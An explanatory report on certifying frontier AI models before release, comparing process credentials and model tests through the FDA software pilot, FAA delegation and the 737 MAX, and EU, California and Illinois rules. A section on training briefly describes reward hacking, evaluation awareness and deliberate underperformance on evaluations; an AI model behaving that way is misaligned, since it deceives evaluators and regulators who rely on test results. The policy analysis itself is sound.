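# Certifying frontier AI systems before release, and what certification does to training

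## What it means to certify an AI system before release

Pre-deployment certification is a formal finding, made before an AI system is released, that the system or its developer meets stated criteria. Airliners and medicines already go through a similar process. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed it for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and China has published a test for generative AI services. Lawmakers define frontier models differently. California's law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would instead cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that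 earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator offering them to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Any certification scheme must choose whether to approve a developer's process and then trust the models it produces, or to examine each finished model. Older industries face the same choice, but AI adds a complication because a developer can train a model on the certification criteria themselves.

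### Certificates, licences and audits

Much of the vocabulary of certification comes from the trade in ordinary goods. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines the general activity as demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements. The object may be a product, process, person or organisation. Testing only determines some characteristic of the object by a set procedure, and certification is a statement made afterwards. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary page that follows the same standard, defines it as third-party attestation, and a third party must be independent of the supplier and have no interest as a user. A consultant whom the company hires and controls does not qualify. Strictly, neither does a consumer-protection regulator, because ISO/IEC count such regulators among the representatives of users. According to the companion entry, Gaia-X's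 *Attestation*, the statement conveys assurance but carries no legal guarantee of its own.

People who write about AI policy use "certification" more loosely, to include a government's own finding. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, distinguishes voluntary certification, which might help buyers compare products, from mandatory certification before release, which it treats as a form of licensing. Releasing a system without a required licence would be unlawful. NTIA thought it impractical to require a licence for every AI system, but some commenters, including OpenAI, strongly supported licensing the most capable models. Opponents argued that licensing would protect large incumbents from startups and slow even corrections to systems already in use.

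Licensing proposals also differ in what they would require for a licence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, quotes several early ones. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told the US Senate that the country needed guarantees of security before developers deployed their models. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed to make the licence conditional on programmes that the developer maintains, such as risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting.

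Auditors gather information and judge how far something meets requirements set in advance. Their report may or may not lead to a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a demanding form of audit for frontier AI, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information evaluate a developer's systems and practices and verify its claims about safety and security. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports. These audits check compliance with the statute and do not determine whether a given model may go on sale.

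A disclosure duty is even lighter. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, but nobody has to approve either document. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the bargain behind the law, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies gain the power to check the claims.

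In a voluntary evaluation, a developer lets an outsider test the model but is free to decline. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from licensing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in 2026, it limited access to a small group of partners at the US government's request. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, treats the episode as government approval for release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes a pending licensing bill as a formal version of what the administration already does. Both are judgements about the government's power rather than the law. Federal testing, the subject of a June 2026 executive order, was voluntary, and OpenAI did not need a licence to release the model.

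### Two ways to become a lawyer in Wisconsin

Most American states require law graduates to pass a bar examination before they may practise. Wisconsin exempts only graduates of its own two law schools, the University of Wisconsin and Marquette, a rule called diploma privilege. According to the Wisconsin Court System's *Admission to the practice of law in Wisconsin*, the school certifies these graduates' legal competence, and the state's Board of Bar Examiners certifies only their character and fitness.

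The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Admission to the Bar* sets the conditions for diploma privilege. The school must have full approval from the American Bar Association. It must certify that the graduate earned at least 84 semester credits, 60 of them in listed areas of law, and that at least 30 of those 60 came from ten compulsory subjects, which range from contracts to wills. If the court asks, the dean must file a statement of the courses taught and the share of time each gives to the required subjects. The University of Wisconsin Law School's *Wisconsin Diploma Privilege Requirements* (2025) adds that students must earn at least a C average in both the compulsory subjects and the 60 credits. These students therefore do take examinations, which their own teachers set and mark.

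Other applicants take an exam that their school does not write. It combines the Multistate Bar Examination, which a national body develops, with essays that the Board sets. Before the exam, the Board must give each applicant a list of the topics from which the essays will come and announce the passing score, but the rule does not require it to reveal the questions.

Diploma privilege is a process credential, in which the state approves a law school's methods and trusts its graduates on that basis. The bar examination is a mandatory test, which the law requires the graduates themselves to take. In AI, the developer corresponds to the law school and the model to the graduate. A process credential would go to a developer whose methods, staff, records and controls an authority judges sound. A mandatory test would apply to each model before release, however it was made.

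Both routes have weaknesses. A law school has an interest in its graduates' success, and many other states require lawyers admitted this way in Wisconsin to pass their own bar examination. An examination samples only a small part of a lawyer's work, and candidates cram for it. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because, unlike a new lawyer, a model that passes is deployed in as many copies as its customers want, and its developer may alter it the following week.

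### What to ask of any scheme

In the slides *Self Declaration and Attestation* (2021), Warren Merkel of the US standards agency NIST reduces conformity assessment to four questions: how the object should perform, how anyone knows that it does, who says so, and what assurance there will be next week. For AI, it helps to divide these questions differently and ask what is being examined, who examines it, what the pass mark is, how much the authority publishes, and what happens if the system fails.

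Three bills before Congress differ widely on what certification would require. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before sale. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Both would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. It also matters who chooses and pays the examiners. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, the companies themselves will hire the external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

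The pass mark separates systems that may be released from those that may not. It can be a number, like the bar examiners' passing score, or a finding that rests on judgement. The SAFE draft combines a rule with a judgement. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could also block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. A numerical mark is easier to predict and to contest in court, and developers can see exactly how much improvement is enough.

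An authority might publish any combination of a test's topics, questions, marking scheme, pass mark and results. Wisconsin's examiners announce the topics and the pass mark. In a held-out test, the developer has not seen the items and cannot train on them. The US government has been more secretive. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. This secrecy protects the items, but it also prevents outsiders from telling what a good result means.

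Failure may lead to a ban, a restricted release, or another attempt. In Wisconsin, a candidate who fails the bar exam may inspect the marked essay paper but can no longer be admitted later based on practice in another state. The right to resubmit is more useful to a developer than to a law graduate, because each result gives the developer information about how to change the model. Merkel's question about next week stays open even after a pass. NTIA cites a comment from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, that assessments before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings.

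### High scores and low scores

A developer passes a required-behaviour test when its model shows a specified behaviour, such as refusing a listed kind of request. Everyone involved wants a high score. Suppose the examiner draws 300 requests at random from those the model will meet in use, and the model handles all of them correctly. A model that mishandles one request in a hundred would get all 300 right with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a perfect score is fair evidence that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. If the developer has trained the model on those 300 requests, or if real users phrase things differently, the same score is much weaker evidence.

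A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, and a high score brings restrictions. One proposed subject is AI research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides summarises it, would have federal evaluators test directly whether a frontier model can do such research on its own. A developer that wants an unrestricted release has reason to hope for a low score, but customers will pay for a model that is good at research and programming.

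If a model breaks into a network during an evaluation, that shows it has the capability. Failure is weaker evidence, because the evaluator may have given the model poor instructions or too few tools, or stopped too early. The effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a low score means little without a good deal of it. A developer that does its own elicitation can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by not trying very hard.

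The two kinds of test can interfere with each other. Refusal training raises the score on a required-behaviour test and may lower the score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the model refuses the task. Anyone who gets past the refusal may still be able to use the capability. To measure it, an evaluator therefore needs a version of the model that does not refuse.

### How a criterion gets into training

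Developers build a frontier model in stages, and a published criterion can enter at each of them.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The developer influences what the model learns by choosing the documents. It can add material on subjects that a test covers, or remove, say, technical papers on dangerous viruses so that the model knows less about them. A published test may also get in by accident, because the software that collects training text can pick up questions and answers from the web. A later model may then seem to work out an answer that it is recalling.

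Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with the response the developer wants, and adjusts the model to make such responses more likely. If the list of forbidden requests is published, the developer's staff can write thousands of variations and a refusal for each. Whether the model learns to refuse dangerous requests however they are worded, or only the familiar wordings, depends on how varied the examples are. Overfitting to the test means improving on a test without a matching improvement in what the test was meant to measure.

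In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A developer can copy the test's format into the tasks and its marking scheme into the reward. Training then reinforces whatever scores well, even when the scorer is wrong. If the scorer identifies refusals by a stock apology, the model may learn to apologise and then answer anyway. It may also learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behave better when it detects a test.

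A developer can raise its test score without training on the test by choosing among several versions of a model. Developers commonly produce several versions and release one. If ten versions would each get 90 percent right in the long run, chance moves each one's score on a 500-question test by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score around 92 percent, and a developer that submits it gains two points without improving the model. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this if the developer can see the scores before choosing.

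Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Training to published criteria can still be useful. An authority that requires models to refuse help with poisons presumably wants developers to train for that, and the score misleads only to the extent that it rises faster than the behaviour improves. Criteria for a process credential affect the model less directly, because a rule about staff or record-keeping contains no test questions for a model to learn, though a company can still become good at producing the records.

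### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires a frontier model to pass a test or obtain a certificate before release. The MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER proposals are not law, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). California and Illinois have binding laws on disclosure and audit, but neither state requires a model to achieve a passing score before release.

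## Certifying the maker: the FDA's software pilot and Boeing's delegated inspectors

American regulators have experimented with trusting producers in both medicine and aviation. From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a pilot in which it appraised makers of medical software, hoping to review fewer of their products individually. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies every new airliner design, but it lets the manufacturer's employees make many of the findings that the certificate is based on.

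### The FDA appraises software companies

The pilot covered software that does a medical job without being part of a hardware device, such as a phone app that checks for an irregular heartbeat. FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the pilot's working model, observed that hardware makers modify their products every few months to years, while software developers do so every few weeks to months. Congress had designed the device review system in 1976, and applying it to software could delay a fix as easily as a new feature.

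The FDA proposed to judge companies by five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a "proactive culture", meaning one that watches for problems and learns from them. A team would spend two to five days with a company, talk to its clinical and technical staff, and check how it had applied its processes to a sample of products. The company would define the business unit to be appraised and propose the indicators the FDA would use to track it afterwards. This suited an industry with many ways of working, but it also allowed commercial measures. In one of the agency's examples, a company tracks how well it learns from real-world data by how fast it gets changes to market and whether users like the new features, as well as by counts of defects and complaints.

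Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA limited the number to nine because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which it cites in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). The Act requires a federal agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before it puts identical reporting demands to ten or more parties.

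A precertified company would still have faced some product review, depending on its experience and the software's risk. Level 1 companies, which met all five principles but had a limited track record, could have sold certain lower-risk products without review. Level 2 required a proven record and extended the exemption to some moderate-risk products. At both levels, software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition would have needed a streamlined review when it was new and after major changes, but not after minor ones.

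In the streamlined review, FDA staff would have examined what was specific to the product: its clinical algorithm and data, hazard analysis, security threats, labelling and measured performance. They would have skipped documents that mainly show an orderly development process, because the appraisal had already covered that. The company would then have reported its indicators periodically, perhaps every quarter. A merger, a major restructuring or a recurring safety problem could have triggered a new appraisal.

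### Why the pilot ended

The FDA tested the idea by assembling mock applications from the appraisals and streamlined reviews and comparing them with the ordinary applications for the same products. The ordinary review always decided whether a product could go on sale.

Several of the obstacles were legal. The FDA had confined the pilot to the De Novo route, which is for devices of low or moderate risk with no equivalent on the market, and the nine companies produced few suitable products. Each De Novo decision also sets conditions for later devices of the same kind, so rules devised for a pilot company would have bound competitors outside the pilot. The FDA also could not demand more information than existing law required, and although participants volunteered a good deal, it came in forms that were hard to compare. The agency concluded that the approach was impractical under its existing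 powers and that a new system would need legislation. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, at least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority.

The pilot also exposed problems that a new statute would not have solved. FDA staff began the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. They collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted the common ones into nine categories, including complaints, defects and security. Appraisal summaries worked best for reviewers as either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report, because anything in between raised more questions than it answered.

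More important for AI, the FDA found that appraising a company could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. It was not yet ready to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The agency had started from the premise that rigorous processes produce safe software. The pilot gave it a better view of those processes but tested the premise poorly, because there were few volunteers and they had few eligible products.

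### Approving changes in advance

Congress addressed the problem of frequent updates more narrowly in December 2022, when it gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which covers a described range of future changes to one product. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If a later change stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Any other change is subject to the usual rules.

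Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan would state how it will collect the images, which test images it will keep out of training, and the lowest detection rate it will accept. The FDA would trust the company to follow a procedure, but only for a product the agency had already examined and within limits the agency had set.

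A change control plan works best when someone can describe the change and its likely effects beforehand. Retraining a stroke detector alters one function, but fine-tuning a frontier model to refuse more requests about poisons may also change how it answers a worried parent or a chemistry student. A plan for such a model would need tests well beyond the behaviour the developer meant to alter, and the developer would have to run them after every update.

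### Who checks an aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's finding that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules. The agency first settles a certification basis, the list of requirements for that design. Many are very specific. *Certified Safe* cites one that requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for novel features, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them. The manufacturer then agrees with the FAA on a plan for showing compliance with each item, runs the tests and analyses, and submits the results. FAA pilots fly some of the tests. A separate production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build aircraft that match the approved design.

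Software is harder to certify this way because no practical number of test flights could exercise every path through a flight-control program. The FAA therefore accepts a process standard, DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software by the worst consequence of a failure, from level A, where the result could be catastrophic, to level E, where safety is unaffected. A level A developer must meet 71 objectives for planning, requirements, coding, testing and the control of changes. The developer must trace requirements to the code and the tests, and show that each condition in a logical decision can independently change the outcome. Meeting these objectives is good evidence that the program does what its requirements specify, but a program that faithfully implements dangerous requirements can still make the aircraft dangerous.

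The FAA also delegates certification work, through a system called Organization Designation Authorization. Under this system, a manufacturer maintains a unit of its own employees who approve technical data and determine compliance on the agency's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than fifty. The arrangement gives the agency access to engineers who know the aircraft far better than its own staff could, but those engineers represent the regulator while Boeing pays them.

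### The 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from one sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added this flight-control software because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose angles. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

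Boeing had changed MCAS during development. The original version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and only when two kinds of measurement agreed. Boeing extended it to low speeds, made it depend on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported that the certification documents had not treated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The FAA knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

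The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further in its September 2020 report, which blamed faulty technical assumptions, concealment by Boeing and grossly insufficient FAA oversight. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while the safety analysis assumed a response in about four seconds. Several of Boeing's delegated representatives knew of the result, but none reported it to the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

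Some of the concealment had nothing to do with delegation. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extent of MCAS. That group had removed the system from its training report, so airlines' manuals and courses left it out. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle the fraud conspiracy charge. Even if the FAA had made every finding itself, it could still have approved the aircraft without the withheld facts, although its engineers would have had more chances to discover them.

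Delegation had defenders even after the crashes. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and recommended keeping it, with improvements. Congress also kept delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, but added safeguards. The FAA must now approve the individuals who serve in a manufacturer's unit, and managers may not interfere with their work. Applicants must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must also validate the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.

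### Type certification for a frontier model

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador adapts the aircraft process to AI. He imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy and divides a model's life into phases. At the end of most phases, the developer needs approval to continue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since drawn his own comparison with the FAA.

During planning, the developer consults the agency informally and reports how much computing it intends to use. Projects above 10²⁶ operations enter the process, and the agency can also include somewhat smaller projects with unusual features.

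Before training starts, the developer applies for a training authorization. In the application, it describes the model's architecture, data and intended use, shows that the data centres are secure, and predicts, within a tolerance range, what the model will be able to do at successive checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). A board of agency officials and independent experts examines these predictions because they determine how strict the precautions must be. The developer risks a halt if it underestimates the model's abilities, but has to pay for unnecessary safeguards if it overestimates them.

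During training, the developer tests the checkpoints. If a result falls outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its later predictions, and the board can tighten security or stop the run. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer write the certification basis, for which the agency is mainly responsible, and the developer's plan for demonstrating each item on it. The gate at the end of training requires both documents and the final model.

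The developer then carries out the planned experiments and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. Agency staff, who have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the experiments without telling the developer which ones, and may add private tests. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can supply more evidence, alter the model, or ask for approval for a narrower use in which that requirement does not apply. Altering the model means repeating a large share of the earlier tests. A successful applicant receives instructions for continued safety and a deployment card that lists the permitted uses.

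After release, the agency and the developer keep testing the model as elicitation methods improve. The developer reports incidents and lets inspectors in, and the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate. When the developer fine-tunes the model to fix a safety problem, it notifies the agency and generally keeps the model on sale while a sample of tests is run.

Salvador rates five unsolved problems as deep, meaning that the scheme can't succeed without significant further work on them. The agency would have to write a list of requirements that together amount to safety, and find experiments that can demonstrate each one. It would also have to catch any company that deploys an uncertified model, even if only for its own staff. And it would have to do all this without the United States losing its lead in AI.

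His remaining serious problem is the computing threshold. He cites forecasts that the cost of matching the abilities of a 10²⁶-operation model will fall from over $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million by 2028. If the threshold stays the same, dangerous models will fall below it as methods improve, while cheaper hardware will bring many more developers above it. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload but leave more dangerous models uncovered.

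A shortage of staff could recreate Boeing's problem in AI certification. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, whereas only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government. Salvador suggests that the AI agency might pass much of the work to applicants, for instance by requesting automated evaluations from developers it trusts more. Those developers would then produce the evidence for their own approval, as Boeing's unit did.

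### What AI developers can offer as grounds for trust

A process credential is informative when the producer has a long safety record, its methods are stable, and the authority knows how the product tends to fail. Boeing met these conditions about as well as any company could. It had been building 737s for half a century, and faulty sensors are among the most familiar hazards in aviation. But the FAA could not tell from Boeing's record that this particular system had a dangerous design.

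AI developers have a much shorter track record. Suppose a developer has released ten frontier models without a serious accident. If each release independently carried a one-in-four chance of such an accident, the developer would still have about a 6 percent chance (0.75¹⁰) of a clean record. Ten clean releases can therefore rule out little more than very high risks. Heavy daily use provides far better evidence about common faults, such as invented citations, but not about rare disasters or abilities that only the next model will have. American airlines, by comparison, operate more than ten million flights a year. Salvador notes that there had been only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. That count predates the January 2025 collision over the Potomac River, which killed 67 people, and excludes the MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines abroad.

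Frontier developers all go through roughly the same stages of pretraining and fine-tuning, which is why Salvador thinks gates would fit, but the methods used within a stage change quickly. He gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. It immediately improved the performance of sufficiently capable models, without retraining. An appraisal of a developer's safety tests made before that discovery would have been little help in judging whether the tests still measured the model's full abilities.

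Knowledge of failure modes is weakest. Many FAA rules address a specific thing that can go wrong. For example, a flight attendant must have an emergency way into the cockpit in case both pilots are incapacitated. For commercial space launches, the agency can require that the expected number of casualties from certain hazards stay below 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, whom Salvador cites, point out that approval regulation usually works with large samples and well-defined risks. A regulator that lists the harms it has already seen may also assume that nothing much worse can happen.

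AI developers would have a stronger incentive than Boeing had to be honest with the agency certifying them. Their models go out of date quickly, so they would need approval repeatedly, and a company caught deceiving the agency could expect slower and stricter reviews while its competitors moved ahead. Salvador thinks this would deter most cheating. The incentive is weaker when a single model seems valuable enough to justify the risk, or when the company can profit from using the model internally without approval.

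Some parts of a developer's process are nevertheless easier to certify. Inspectors know how to check whether a data centre resists intruders, and Salvador would let the agency certify sites in advance for models up to a given level of security. He gives the developer's record a smaller role. The board could supervise an experienced applicant less closely but would still require evidence about each new model.

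## Audits of AI developers in the EU, California and Illinois

The European Union, California and Illinois already regulate the developers of frontier models, mainly by examining how they manage risk. None of the three sets a score that every frontier model must reach before release. The EU also has a more traditional conformity assessment for AI systems used in sensitive settings, but the developer still chooses most of the thresholds.

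### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or if it is intended for listed areas such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. The rules for these systems do not yet apply. When they do, a provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system.

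For most of the listed purposes, the provider will assess itself, using a procedure called internal control, and no outsider has to see its technical documentation before the system goes on sale. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its own documentation. It also confirms that its design process and its monitoring plans for after the sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and electrical appliances.

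A notified body is an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. Of the purposes listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require one, and the provider can choose internal control instead if it has fully applied the official European standards. The notified body reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's evidence is inadequate, and return for periodic audits. AI in a medical device or another regulated product goes through the existing procedure for that product.

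These assessments do cover a finished system, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider tests the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance and reports the accuracy in the instructions for use. Suppose two companies sell software that shortlists job applicants. One could require 85 percent agreement with experienced recruiters and the other 92 percent, and both could pass if they justified their figures. If a system will keep learning after sale, the provider can describe the planned changes in the original assessment and make them later without a new assessment, as with the FDA's change control plans.

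### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has different rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which need no notified body or CE mark. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

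The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act. Under the chapter on safety and security, the developer first writes a framework for assessing and managing systemic risks. The framework defines risk tiers, largely by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards the developer expects to need at each tier. The developer gives the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

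For each new model, the developer must then consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It gathers evidence about each risk, works out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The Code requires evaluators to try as hard as realistic attackers would to draw out the model's capabilities, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They also need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible.

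The developer compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards and assess it again. Otherwise it can proceed, but must give the AI Office a report by the time it places the model on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describes the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgement.

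The Code also requires evaluation by qualified outsiders, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without outsiders if it searched early and publicly but found nobody suitable, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The outside evaluators cannot veto a release. The Act does not require third-party evaluation, and CSIS describes the issue as controversial in Europe.

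The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The Commission can later examine the model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The Code covers the developer's methods, as a process credential does, and also requires testing of each model, but it lets the developer set the pass mark and decide whether the model has met it.

### California makes developers keep their promises

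California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large frontier AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, governs itself and secures unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers and creates a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state's emergency services office (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

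SB 53 makes a developer's policy legally binding but lets the developer choose most of the policy's content. For example, one developer might promise to delay any model that gives substantial help to an untrained person making a biological weapon, and another might promise to "consider appropriate measures" in the same situation. The attorney general would find it much easier to show that the first developer had broken its promise.

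According to CSIS, California's legislature added a requirement that developers hire a third-party evaluator to its bill in July 2025, but removed it from the final text. Developers need only disclose whether they used one. New York dropped a similar requirement from its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, after fierce opposition.

### The 2026 laws on California's auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors of AI companies. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An auditor applying for this status must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency evaluates the auditors, who then assess the AI developers that hire them. The state does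 not examine any models. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. An audit also gives developers little legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can cite it as evidence of care but can still lose.

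The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill as giving developers civil immunity for harms from models that an approved private body had certified. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut, and later dropped the presumption too. Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The enacted law gives them less reason to do either.

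Legislators also moved the bill away from judging products. The version before the Assembly in July 2026 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and more advanced safety standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The advanced standards would have covered a system's safety and reliability in operation and whether its remaining risk was appropriate to its purpose. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the standards. Under an earlier draft, auditors conducting a covered audit would have assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final text, they assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

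The second law, AB 1405, uses the same definition and regulates everyone who sells such audits. From January 2029, auditors must join a public registry before offering audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants submit a description of their services, any certifications they hold and their operating procedure, but do not have to pass an examination. Registered auditors must have the necessary skills and may not review their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client in the previous year and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Staff may not negotiate for a job with the client while working on the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for a year afterwards.

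The auditor's report goes to the client. It must identify deficiencies, assess whether the client followed its own safety protocols within the scope of the audit, and disclose any evidence or access that the auditor lacked. Without this disclosure, an auditor who saw only the documents the client chose to hand over could issue the same clean report as one who had searched the client's records.

These laws could improve the quality of audits, but they create little demand for them. The Assembly committee noted in July that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, and neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 added one.

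### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The Act also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. It resembles the California and New York laws in most respects, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of those states requires an independent audit.

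According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and reports its findings with recommendations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and ensures that staff follow the framework. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

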